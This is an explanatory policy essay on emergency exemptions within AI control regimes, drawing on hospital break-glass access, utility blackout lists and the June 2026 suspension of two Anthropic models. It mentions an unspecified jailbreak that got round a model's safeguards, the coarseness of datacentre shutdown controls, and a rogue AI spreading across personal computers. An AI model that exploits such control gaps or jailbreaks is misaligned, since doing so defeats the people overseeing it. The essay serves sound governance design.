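# Emergency exemptions in AI control regimes: how to design them without creating loopholes

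## What AI control regimes restrict and why emergencies strain them

An AI control regime is a set of binding rules for limiting, monitoring or stopping the development or use of AI systems. Governments consider such rules because a capable system can help someone attack a computer network or design a weapon, and because its operators may lose control of it. But hospitals, power companies and other organizations also use AI, so restricting it can interrupt critical services, meaning those whose loss would quickly endanger life, health or public safety. An emergency exemption is temporary permission to do what a rule forbids when there is an urgent danger. Its drafters have to let critical services continue without giving everyone else a way to avoid the rule.

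### Compute limits, monitoring and shutdown orders

Training creates or changes a model. Inference runs a finished model to produce outputs, such as the reading of a medical scan. Computing for both is usually measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and the size of a training run is its total FLOP. A thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, perform about 10²⁴ FLOP in twelve days. Hospitals mostly run models that somebody else has trained, so a ban on new training would not interrupt their scan readings, but a limit on inference may.

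A compute limit is a ceiling on the computing power used to train or run AI, usually counted in FLOP or in chips. So far, such limits are only proposals. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Miotti and colleagues, would license AI development according to compute thresholds, and draft treaties set similar thresholds. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) compares that plan with four others. It separates the power to restrict training from the power to restrict inference because a cap on training comes too late once a dangerous model exists.

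Monitoring obliges developers or the owners of computers to let an authority see what they are doing. California's SB 53 already requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and to alert an authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The legal scholar Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that the statute gives nobody the power to interrupt the model after such a report. Closer monitoring has only been proposed. Some designs that Perez cites would make AI chips stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator periodically renewed their authorisation. A missed renewal would affect a hospital that relied on those chips in the same way as a shutdown.

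A shutdown order is an official order to suspend, restrict or stop an AI system. Under Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, state agencies can require a system to be temporarily suspended or recalled after a serious incident. In the EU, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Providers that don't comply can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments and found binding stop requirements in only seven, none of which fully covers how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. The United States has no AI-specific power to halt a running system, though the AI Kill Switch Act, a July 2026 bill, would create one.

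Emergencies strain all of these controls because the tools ready for use are coarse. Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to controls on a whole datacentre, such as switches that disable its chips, but judge that controls built into individual chips or software lack working prototypes. Those finer controls would often be needed to keep a hospital's work running while stopping another user's work on the same machines. For a rogue AI system that had spread across personal computers, they suggest research into cutting off parts of the electrical grid, which would affect hospitals too.

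Stopping a system abruptly can itself cause harm. Perez notes that a sudden halt in a chemical plant can trigger the release that the operators fear. Legislators have rarely considered this kind of harm, and Perez found only two proposals that do. One was California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

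### The June 2026 withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The clearest example of a sudden stop began with an export control. On 9 June 2026 the US company Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to partners in Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for defensive security work. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access to Mythos through that programme earlier in the month.

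On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both models, whether they were inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, but the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Because the order took effect immediately, it switched both models off for everybody. Its other models stayed available.

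The government has not published the directive, and Perez, writing in October, still described its legal basis as unstated. Reuters journalists saw a copy, and Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) carries their account. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invoked the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to require a licence, which one expert called the first use of that power. Other experts doubted that export rules cover a model that customers use remotely. Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models. Anthropic answered that the jailbreak had turned up only minor flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

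The ban quickly drew complaints. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that more than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift it, arguing that it had taken the best models away from the people who defend computer systems. In a letter to the Commerce Department on 18 June, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) warned about the precedent and listed critical infrastructure and healthcare among the fields that increasingly build on advanced AI. On 23 June a legal-technology company sued, alleging "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

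Access came back in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations on a list attached to his letter and for foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he reserved the right to change the list at any time and left Fable 5 under restriction. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) counted more than 100 US institutions on the list, including major companies and government agencies.

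Anthropic described the organisations cleared first as ones that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". But the government did not explain how it chose them (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). Without their names, outsiders cannot tell whether any of them was a hospital. Foreign Glasswing partners and the general public had to wait. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new safeguard against the jailbreak (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the order.

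Infrastructure operators waited two weeks for access, which they got through negotiations between one company and one department. Hospitals and utilities had no procedure for requesting access on the first night. The order also required the provider to distinguish users by nationality, which it could not do. An exemption for hospitals would have failed in the same way unless Anthropic already knew which accounts belonged to hospitals. However, the episode is weak evidence of what happens when a critical service loses its AI, because Fable 5 had been public for three days, hardly long enough for anyone to depend on it, and customers could fall back on older models.

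### Four ways to make an exception

Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to flag strokes on brain scans at night, when no radiologist is in the building. A regulator orders the provider to suspend the model. The hospital's fallback, meaning whatever keeps the service running without the restricted AI, is to phone a radiologist at home, which delays urgent treatment. The law could accommodate this hospital in four ways.

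| Form | Who decides | When | For how long | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing exclusion | Whoever writes the rule | Before any order exists | Until someone amends the rule | The rule leaves out diagnostic AI in hospitals, so the order never applies |
| Waiver | The regulator, on application | In advance, for a named case | Until the date in the permit | Months ago the hospital obtained permission to keep this model through a suspension |
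| Emergency exemption | An official with power to grant it | After the danger has arisen | Hours or days | The hospital calls a duty officer, who allows the model for 72 hours |
| Break-glass access | The user | At the moment of need | For the case in hand | The doctor on duty overrides the block for one patient; the override leaves a log, and a reviewer examines it afterwards |

A standing exclusion is the quickest option in a nighttime emergency because nobody has to request it, but it also applies during the day, when there is no emergency and a radiologist is at work downstairs. A waiver fits its case more closely, but the hospital has to foresee the need. An emergency exemption doesn't require that foresight, though it depends on an official who is reachable and able to judge the claim. Break-glass access removes the wait for an official by trusting the doctor, so nearly all the control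 comes from the log and the after-the-event review of whether the use was justified and stayed within its limits.

Existing rules do not always fit one row of the table. Vietnam's law gives AI systems already in operation a grace period of twelve months before its duties apply, or eighteen months in healthcare, education and finance. This is close to a standing exclusion, except that it expires and the authorities can still seek a suspension if they find a risk of serious harm. South Korean agencies can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and the recipient must comply unless it has "good cause" not to. A hospital might try to use that clause to claim an exception for itself. Lutnick's list of 26 June most resembles a waiver, since it named its beneficiaries and let them act without applying each time. However, it had no end date, and he could withdraw it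 at will.

### Wrongful grants and wrongful refusals

Whichever form of exemption a drafter picks, someone will sometimes allow a false or needless claim or block a genuine one. Perez describes a similar pair of errors with the stop button beside an escalator. In February 2026, riders at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, passed a trapped man for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later. But pressing it for no reason can injure the people riding. The comparison with AI extends only to these two errors, because an escalator's hazard is in plain sight, while an official who hears a claim for an exemption usually has to take much of it on trust.

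That is why reducing one error tends to increase the other. Genuine and false claims look alike at first, and the official has little time to check them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hundred organisations ask for exemptions during a suspension and eighty have a real emergency. If a signed statement is enough, perhaps 78 genuine claims and 14 false ones succeed. If the official also demands documents and confirmation from a second manager, only two false claims succeed, but 24 genuine ones fail because, for example, a hospital in a crisis has no time for paperwork and cannot reach its second manager. Better evidence can reduce both errors at once, but an emergency leaves little time to gather it unless the hospital filed it beforehand.

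How strictly an official should judge emergency claims depends on the harm each kind of error would do. Let p be the probability that a claim is genuine, L the harm from refusing a genuine claim, and H the harm from granting a false one. The expected harm is (1 − p) × H from granting a claim and p × L from refusing it, so the official should grant it when p is greater than H / (H + L). This threshold is 10% if a wrongful refusal does nine times as much harm as a wrongful grant, and 90% if the reverse is true. It is probably near 10% for a hospital that wants one more night of scan readings from a familiar model, and nearer 90% for a laboratory that wants to resume training a dangerous model. The drafter can also lower H by narrowing the exemption. A false claim does less harm if the permission lasts six hours and covers only brain scans, so a narrow exemption can be easier to get.

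Anthropic faced the same trade-off in the software that screens requests to Fable 5. It set the filters to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through. The filter it added in June stops the reported jailbreak in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags innocent coding work more often. Exemptions involve the same trade-off with different stakes, because an older model answers a programmer's request when the filter blocks it, while a hospital may have no comparable substitute.

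Nobody has good figures on whether too little control of AI is a more common error than too much. Perez used two language models to code 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm and found that nothing stopped the system in about 80% of them. This is only weak evidence for stricter control, because the incidents come from the AI Incident Database, which collects harms that AI systems caused or nearly caused. It would rarely include a patient who suffered because somebody switched an AI system off.

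### When an exemption becomes a loophole

A loophole lets a forbidden activity continue because of how an exemption is worded or applied. One wrongful grant is a mistake, but it becomes a loophole when others can get around the rule the same way. For example, a developer might rent a hospital's servers to train a model because a standing exclusion covers "AI used in hospitals", or a duty officer might renew a hospital's 72-hour exemption every third day without asking whether it has found a night radiologist. A count of violations would miss both cases because neither the developer nor the hospital has broken the rule.

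Activity that the rule never covered is a separate problem, because tightening exemptions does not restrict it. In June, Anthropic tested older and rival models and found that many could identify the same software flaws that Fable 5 had identified in the report behind the directive. Anyone could still lawfully use those models.

Strict rules also don't reliably make people comply. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former US deputy national cyber director, warned in Bloomberg Government that a blunt restriction can "push workarounds into less transparent channels". A hospital that cannot get an exemption may run a freely downloadable model on a spare computer, where no regulator has a log of what the model does.

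## Emergency access in hospitals: how it works and how it is misused

Hospital staff can normally open only the patient records that their job requires. For about twenty years, hospitals have used break-glass access to let staff override this limit in exceptional cases, such as when a doctor treats an unconscious stranger. Record systems log these overrides, and researchers who counted them and read the reasons staff gave found that few involved an emergency.

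### One override, step by step

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the main US federal law on health privacy, requires hospitals and other holders of electronic health data to have a procedure for obtaining the data they need in an emergency. They can design the procedure themselves, and break-glass access is a common choice.

São João Hospital in Porto, the second largest in Portugal, has a well-documented version. A Portuguese law of 2005 restricts genetic information to designated professionals, and the hospital put eleven doctors on its list. Farinha, Cruz-Correia and colleagues (2010), in *A Case Study of Break the Glass in Healthcare*, describe what happens when any other doctor tries to open a genetic report:

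1. The record system finds that the doctor is not on the list and refuses to show the report.
2. A window warns the doctor about the law and the possible consequences of going on.
3. To continue, the doctor has to give a reason, either by choosing a ready-made one or by writing one.
4. The report opens.
5. The system logs the time, the session, the report and the reason. It also logs doctors who turn back at the warning.
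6. Once a week, the doctor's superior receives a summary by email.
7. The permission covers only that report, so the doctor must override again to read another.
8. The superior can demand a justification or begin disciplinary action.

Other hospitals set a time limit instead. *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*, a report by Norway's national audit office, describes tests at four large hospital trusts in the spring of 2014. After an override, access lasted one hour in Oslo and 24 hours at the University Hospital of North Norway. There, one person's override also opened the record to other staff for those 24 hours, whether or not they were treating the patient.

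Some current systems also notify the patient. Patients Know Best, a British company, runs a record service that professionals from different organisations share. According to its *Access a patient record in an emergency (Break the glass access)*, a professional who selects emergency access sees a warning that the system will log the event, and can then read the record until logging out. Registered patients get an email and can look up who has used emergency access to their record. The organisation's privacy officer gets a report of every case.

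Patients are useful reviewers because they usually know who was treating them that day. St. Olavs Hospital in Trondheim told Riksrevisjonen that it had discovered snooping only through specific suspicions and tips from patients. But patients have to know that someone opened their record, and the email from Patients Know Best reaches only registered patients.

### Few overrides are emergencies

The warning in Porto turns people away. In its first fifteen weeks, users outside the authorised group tried to open genetic reports 385 times and gave up 177 times (46%). Before the hospital introduced the warning, all such attempts succeeded. Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues (2013), in *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, followed the same system until December 2012 and found nearly the same proportion. The log cannot show whether the people who gave up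 were curious colleagues or doctors who needed the report and feared trouble.

Norwegian hospitals have one override for legitimate work that the normal permissions don't cover and another for emergencies, which makes their figures easier to interpret. In one widely used record system, staff call these green-light and blue-light access. *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014) counts uses of both at a hospital trust in southern Norway and also gives figures from a doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (Røstad, 2009).

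| Hospitals and period | Overrides | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| São João, Porto, May 2009 to December 2012 | 3,071, or 55% of attempts by users outside the authorised group | In 1,229 cases the user chose "urgency" as the reason |
| Eight hospitals in central Norway, one month | 54,096 general overrides, or 17% of all record openings | 67 emergency overrides, counted separately |
| Sørlandet hospital trust, August and September 2013 | 33,577 of both kinds | 180 of them were emergency overrides |

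In central Norway, staff used the emergency override about once in every 4,700 record openings and the general override about once in every six. Røstad concluded that exceptions had become too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions. The log was also too large, and the reasons recorded in it too uninformative, for anyone to audit it for misuse.

The share can be even higher when measured by patients rather than by record openings. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records through overrides. That study may have used the same hospitals' logs, so it may not be independent confirmation.

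The general override exists for legitimate work, and most people who used it probably had a good reason, so these counts don't show that one opening in six was misuse. They are also more than a decade old and come from only two countries.

### How much misuse there is

Two studies tried to pick out suspicious uses of emergency access. *Misuse of 'Break-the-Glass' Policies in Hospitals* (Stark, Gewald and colleagues, 2018) sorted more than 60,000 transactions at a large university medical centre into plausible and questionable ones, and checked the results by hand and with outside experts. The hospital's data protection officer could then examine the questionable cases instead of a random sample. *Behavior analysis in the medical sector* (2018) compared each user's break-the-glass behaviour with that of their peers at Amsterdam's Academic Medical Center. Experts at the hospital found the resulting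 profiles useful for investigating suspicious behaviour.

Both methods help a reviewer choose which accesses to check, but an unusual access isn't necessarily improper. For example, the only doctor in a hospital who treats a rare disease will look unusual compared with colleagues.

Hystad cites a survey of 395 Norwegian doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers in which 17.6% admitted having read a patient's record at least once out of curiosity or for another reason they could not defend. In another survey, of 264 staff at Oslo University Hospital, 13.6% said they had read confidential information without a professional reason. These answers cover ordinary access as well as overrides, and people may understate their misconduct.

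By contrast, when the Oslo hospital ran pattern-recognition software over about 7.3 million record openings, it passed only 29 to managers for follow-up. Hystad thinks the gap between that figure and the surveys is large enough to need explaining. The software may have missed most snooping, since a nosy colleague who opens one record during a normal shift leaves almost no pattern.

Logging can also deter people from legitimate work. In the Oslo survey, 14.7% agreed at least slightly that thinking about the log had stopped them from reading something they should have read for professional reasons. The effect on the patient is the same as if access had been wrongly refused, but no one records these cases.

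### How overrides become routine

Staff usually start overriding access controls routinely because their permissions are too narrow for ordinary work. In Porto, users in the authorised group made only 9% of the attempts to open genetic reports after the hospital introduced the warning. In 525 cases, a user outside the group broke the glass and wrote that they were the patient's doctor and had ordered the test. The hospital was making doctors use an emergency override to see the results of tests they had ordered.

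At Sørlandet, the most common reason for an override was internal control or quality assurance, with 10,031 cases in two months. Queries from a clinician treating the patient came next, followed by finishing work after the patient had left. Secretaries averaged about twenty overrides each, and senior doctors fewer than eight. Hystad asked a panel of users to rank their difficulties, and they ranked the lack of suitable automatic permissions first. Røstad's thesis explains that such permissions are hard to write because care is unpredictable and patients move between departments in ways that fixed rules do not capture. It recommends tying access to the course of a patient's treatment.

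Hospitals can also create the problem by putting a barrier around too many records. Some US health systems require staff to break the glass to open any fellow employee's record. The American Medical Association's *Are restrictions requiring “break-the-glass” EHR functionality to access employees’ patient records necessary* (2025) argues against this, noting that HIPAA's privacy rule does not require a blanket barrier and that the extra steps take clinicians' time away from patients. The association would keep the barrier for employees who ask for it. It represents the doctors who must click through the warnings, and it gives no figures for the time lost. Still, its proposal would make the warning rarer, and people are more likely to read a warning they seldom see.

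When staff override access controls routinely, giving a reason becomes a formality. Riksrevisjonen found that the Norwegian hospitals offered preset reasons that staff said fitted their work badly, and that the systems accepted any word or character in place of a reason. Of Porto's three heaviest users, one chose "urgency" for 134 of 137 overrides, another claimed to belong in the authorised group all 131 times, and the third typed 124 times that he or she had requested the patient's test. Any of them may have been telling the truth, but a reviewer could not have learned much from such repetitive entries.

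Something similar happens when staff dismiss prescribing software's warnings about possible drug interactions. In two Saudi hospitals, *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that no reason was selected for 37.7% of overridden alerts. Users typed their own reason in less than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "Gjgfh". Staff dismiss alerts more quickly and more often than they open restricted records, so the exact percentages don't apply to emergency access.

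Staff can get away with empty reasons because hardly anyone reads them. Oslo University Hospital told Riksrevisjonen that its staff opened records more than 100 million times a year. The University Hospital of North Norway had checked its logs 45 times in three years, and St. Olavs estimated about ten checks a year. Most of the departments in the audit did not know how to obtain their own logs. In the US, the University of Michigan Health System produced more than four million log records in one week, according to Fabbri and LeFevre's *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011). Software can match many accesses to an appointment or other known reason. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross Provider Health Data* (2026) puts the share at over 94% in Fabbri and LeFevre's work, but somebody still has to examine the rest.

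Even a planned review can lapse without anyone noticing. Porto's design included a weekly email to each user's superior, but more than three years later Ferreira and colleagues were asking whether anyone was checking the justifications, and if so, how and when.

Managers may respond to complaints about overrides by widening ordinary permissions. Sørlandet gave staff broader access than planned, partly because they found the override cumbersome. Widening permissions in this way turns an exception for particular cases into something close to a standing exclusion. Hospitals sometimes defend broad access by saying that the log will catch any abuse. Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, rejects that defence and says that a care provider that checks its logs must still analyse needs and risks before it assigns permissions.

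A small, separate category for real emergencies works better. Norway's information-security code for health care requires hospitals to follow up every emergency override as a deviation from normal procedure. The Bergen trust did few other log checks but reviewed its emergency overrides every month. Someone at Sørlandet could plausibly have read 180 entries over two months, but not 33,577. But the separation only helps if hospitals restrict access to the override. In North Norway, secretaries and nursing assistants also had the right to use it.

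### The Vanderbilt medication cabinet

Routine overrides of a safety check can kill a patient even when nobody intends harm. Many hospitals keep drugs in automated dispensing cabinets, which normally release a drug to a nurse after a pharmacist has verified the order. An override lets the nurse take the drug without waiting. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use of automated dispensing*, a review of research on these cabinets, describes frequent non-urgent overrides as a recurring problem. The causes include poor training, confusion about which overrides the hospital permits, and queues at the cabinet.

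In December 2017, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville went to a drug cabinet to fetch Versed, a sedative, for a 75-year-old patient who was anxious about a scan. The nurse typed "VE" and found nothing, because the cabinet listed drugs by their generic names and Versed's is midazolam. The nurse then switched to override, which offered a much wider range of drugs, typed the same letters and took vecuronium. The patient died after receiving this drug, which paralyses the muscles, including those needed for breathing.

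The nurse later told Tennessee's nursing board that staff overrode the cabinets every day and could not get even a bag of fluids without doing so. The nurse also said the hospital had told staff to use overrides because a new record system was causing delays. If so, an override had stopped being a sign of danger well before that day.

Investigators found fault with both the nurse and the hospital. The nurse had missed several signs of the mistake. Vecuronium is a powder that must be mixed with liquid, while Versed is already a liquid, and the vial's cap carried a warning about paralysis. Federal inspectors found that the hospital's policy gave no guidance on how to monitor patients after giving them such a drug, and that the hospital had not reported the fatal error to the state as required. In 2022 a jury convicted the nurse of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired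 adult. The judge imposed three years' probation.

Later review could not have saved this patient, because the harm was complete within minutes. An override that released fluids but required a second person to confirm a paralysing drug might have. Similarly, if an AI exemption allows irreversible actions, later review cannot undo them, but a narrower exemption might prevent them.

### When the override unlocks computing power

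A break-glass rule for AI could cover very different uses. In the case of the night-time stroke patient, a doctor overrides a suspension so that a familiar model can read one brain scan. This is close to opening a patient's record in an emergency, because it concerns one patient, a named employee is responsible for it, and a reviewer can check the next morning whether the patient existed and needed the scan.

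Access to computing power is different because it can be used for any purpose. An improper look at a medical record can do lasting damage, and the snooper will remember what it contained after the permission expires, but the damage falls mainly on one patient. A thousand chips of the kind described earlier could perform nearly 10²³ operations during a 24-hour override like the one in North Norway. Someone could use them to read scans, but could also use them to train a model, keep it after the override ended, and run copies on other machines.

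Hospitals can also limit which records an override opens. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes releasing the smallest set of records relevant to the emergency, using labels that describe each record's contents. A doctor treating a suspected overdose might see the medication history but not the fertility clinic's notes. Chips do not come with such labels. A log of chip-hours shows how much computing somebody used, but not necessarily whether the work was medical.

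Break-glass access also depends on deterrence, which is unusually strong in hospitals. The users are employees whom the hospital can identify and discipline. The University Hospital of North Norway dismissed two people and gave nine written warnings over the record-system breaches it registered between 2011 and 2013. A company that rents out computing power may know much less about its customers, as Anthropic found in June when it could not verify its users' nationality. There is also no obvious equivalent of the patient who gets an email and complains, because the people a dangerous model might harm would have no reason to suspect that anyone had trained it.

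Hystad, drawing on Røstad, notes that most safety-critical systems refuse access when in doubt, while health care allows it. This makes sense for hospital records because a doctor who cannot see an allergy may kill the patient, while a needless look usually does less harm. The same weighing of harms supports a user-triggered override for running one scan on an existing model, but not for training or general use of a large cluster.

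The ways overrides become routine in hospitals probably carry over to AI control regimes, since they come from people working under time pressure and not from anything special about medical records. If a hospital has no radiologist at night and its doctors need an override for every scan, they will soon start picking the first reason on the menu. A reviewer will then have trouble telling a real emergency from an ordinary night shift.

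## Deciding which services qualify

When a regulator suspends an AI model, almost every organisation that uses it can describe some harm from losing it. To find the few uses that have to continue, a drafter lists the functions that depend on the restricted AI, estimates how soon serious harm would follow the loss of each, checks for a fallback, and exempts only the functions that have none. A function is a single job, such as reading brain scans at night. Exempting the whole hospital would also cover a great deal of work that can wait.

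### Mapping what depends on the AI

The list has to be ready before any suspension is ordered, because nobody will have time to compile it during one. A hospital can start from its contracts with AI suppliers, but it also has to ask its other software suppliers which models their products use. For each function, it should record the model, where the model runs, who uses it and at what hours.

These lists are likely to get longer. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write that AI is becoming essential to managing the US energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. They contrast a bank, where a failed model may cause an unneeded fraud alert, with a water or electricity utility, where a failed control system may cut off water or power. That is a reason to map functions one by one, since knowing that a sector uses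 AI is little help in predicting what would stop without it.

Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to displace workers gradually, leaving fewer chances for people to step in. A fallback that works now may be gone in three years, once the staff who knew the manual process have left. Because AI needs power, water and telecommunications, the map should also include suppliers. A utility that keeps its own AI during a suspension gains little if the company that forecasts its fuel deliveries loses access to the same model.

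Once the mapping is done, timing determines whether a function needs an exemption. It needs one if serious harm would begin before the fallback could take over, or if the fallback could not handle the load for as long as the order lasts. Suppose patients would begin to suffer harm after two hours, and staff need five hours to set up a manual process. The function qualifies, but only for those five hours. If staff can set up the process in one hour, the function doesn't qualify.

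A fallback can look adequate in a plan and still fail. An older model can't serve as a fallback if the order covers it too. A company that reads radiology scans remotely may be able to handle one hospital's night work, but not the night work of forty hospitals that lose the same model at once. Regulators can see this second problem only by comparing different hospitals' maps, because each hospital's plan will look sound by itself.

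### What the CrowdStrike outage did to hospitals

The best measurements of a sudden loss of software in hospitals come from a failure that did not involve AI. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers, and staff had to repair them by hand. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used scans of US hospitals' internet-facing systems, already under way for a project to detect ransomware attacks, to identify which services stopped responding. Of 2,232 hospitals with available data, 759 (34%) had a disruption. Most of the disrupted services recovered within six hours, but about 8% were down for more than two days.

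Four researchers then classified the 1,098 affected services by function. Of these, 239 (22%) dealt directly with patient care, including fetal monitoring, access to scans and the secure transfer of documents when a patient moves between hospitals. Another 169 (15%) kept hospitals running, for example by scheduling staff, and 58 supported research. The remaining 631 were either unrelated to care or unidentifiable. These included donation pages and websites for medical school alumni.

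An exemption for "hospitals" would have covered the donation pages and the fetal monitors. Sorting the services was also slow, because the researchers visited web addresses, searched for identifying text and read the code behind login pages. A duty officer could not do that during an emergency, which is another reason to make hospitals file their maps in advance.

The scans cannot show whether staff had a workaround inside the building or whether any patient came to harm. The outage also probably exaggerates how many functions a hospital would lose if an AI model were suspended, because CrowdStrike's update disabled whole computers, while a suspended model would normally leave the record system and the phones working. But the outage was short, whereas Fable 5's interruption in June 2026 lasted nineteen days. A cyberattack is a closer comparison for an interruption of that length. *Resilience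 in the Face of Disruption* reports that hospitals spend an average of more than 24 days on backup procedures after a successful attack. Nurses who can manage on paper for one shift may not manage for three weeks, so a map should include how long each fallback can last.

### Four uses in one hospital

The hospital from the earlier example, which has no radiologist in the building at night, uses AI for four jobs. The AI warns nurses of sepsis (an extreme reaction to infection that can kill within hours), moves suspected strokes to the front of the queue of scans, writes up consultations, and prepares bills. One supplier's model does all four, and a regulator suspends it. The times below are invented, and a real hospital would take them from its own records and drills.

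| Use | Serious harm begins after | Fallback | Exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan triage at night | 30 minutes | Radiologist at home, who needs an hour to start reading | Yes, for brain scans at night |
| Scan triage by day | 30 minutes | Radiologist downstairs | No |
| Sepsis alerts | 3 hours | Nurses score pulse, breathing and temperature by hand, starting within an hour | No |
| Note-taking | Several days | Doctors type their own notes | No |
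| Billing | Several weeks | Clerks prepare the bills, or the hospital sends them late | No |

Scan triage appears twice because the same software passes the test only at night. It would fail at night too if the radiologist could open scans on a home computer within ten minutes.

Sepsis alerts are the hardest case to decide. Sepsis is as deadly as a stroke, but the hospital can fall back on hand scoring if its nurses still practise it and enough of them are on duty. A nurse looking after twenty patients can't realistically do it, so a hospital that understaffed has a good claim to an exemption until it can bring in more nurses. It should also have to show that the alerts find patients whom nurses would otherwise miss, because alerts that mostly repeat what nurses already know don't justify an exemption, however serious the disease.

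Losing the note-taking software tires doctors and lengthens clinics, which can eventually affect patients. But if the same software also fills in drug charts, an error or gap in them could cause harm within hours, so the hospital should list that job separately. A hospital that can't bill will eventually struggle to provide care, but it has weeks to apply for an ordinary waiver and does not need an emergency procedure.

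### Fixed lists and general standards

A drafter can write the results into law as a fixed list of services, or as a general standard such as "any service whose loss would endanger life" for an official to apply. A list is quicker to apply in an emergency, and it lets a provider mark the listed accounts beforehand, which Anthropic would have needed to do in June to keep particular users connected. A standard can cover a service that nobody thought of, but the official must then judge an unfamiliar claim under pressure.

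Lists also differ in what they cover. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has identified 55 national critical functions, which include running elections and consumer banking. Elections and banking are important, but few people would die if the AI used in them stopped for a day. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* concentrates on "life-safety critical functions", which is closer to what an emergency exemption needs.

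Listing services by sector is riskier. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) describes a proposal by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation to designate the whole AI sector as critical infrastructure, including frontier models, datacentres and specialised hardware. The group reasonably wants federal help against cyberattacks. But if an AI control regime exempted "critical infrastructure", a term that shutdown bills such as SB 1047 already use, this designation would exempt the developers the regime was meant to control. Drafters should write a list specifically for the exemption rather than borrow one from a law with a different purpose.

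Power companies have long kept lists of customers to protect when they have to cut supply. California's list went wrong during the electricity crisis of 2001, when utilities blacked out groups of customers in turn. The state already protected hospitals, fire stations and other essential customers. When its Public Utilities Commission invited others to apply on grounds of health or safety, thousands did. Applying took little effort and successful applicants were spared the blackouts, so businesses had good reason to try. Each new exemption left fewer customers to share the cuts. Because utilities switched off whole circuits, customers with no claim to protection also kept their power if they shared a circuit with a hospital.

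An AI exemption could attract a similar flood of claims. The shared-circuit problem could also recur, because if the only available control shuts down a whole datacentre, sparing one hospital spares every other customer in the building. But there would be less pressure against false claims than in California, where an undeserved exemption meant more blackouts for somebody else, who might complain. A needless AI exemption adds a little risk for everybody, and probably no one will notice.

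In Texas, the list of facilities protected from blackouts was too short. Many power stations there burn natural gas, and much of the equipment that produces and moves the gas runs on electricity. When a severe freeze forced the grid operator to order blackouts in February 2021, utilities cut power to gas facilities whose operators had never filed the form to be listed. Some operators did not know the form existed. The cuts reduced the supply of gas to power stations, which made the electricity shortage worse. Frozen equipment caused more of the shortage, but the missing paperwork was easier to prevent. One utility, Oncor, added well over a hundred gas facilities to its list during the storm.

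That summer the state legislature told regulators to identify critical gas facilities. The Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas in Texas, proposed a rule that would have let operators decline the designation by filing a form and paying $150. Operators had a reason to decline, because critical facilities could be required to protect their equipment against cold weather. Legislators objected, and in November 2021 the commission adopted a version with a narrower opt-out.

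The two lists failed for different reasons. In California, customers gave up almost nothing for protected status, so too many wanted it. In Texas, the list depended on operators filing a form that some had never heard of. The cold-weather duty was added only after the storm, and it gave operators who did know about the status a reason to refuse it, even though other people's heating depended on them. An AI regime that requires exempt services to keep logs and practise their fallbacks should expect some to stay off the list and hope for leniency during an emergency. The regulator should therefore decide who is on the list, using maps that operators must file, and should not let a service decline if others depend on it.

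A sensible clause would combine a list with a short general standard. The list would name specific functions, such as emergency scan reading and water treatment control, and each would be eligible only while it has no fallback. The standard would cover functions the drafters missed, and applicants using it would have to show how soon harm would begin. Whenever an official uses the standard, the regulator should consider adding that function to the list.

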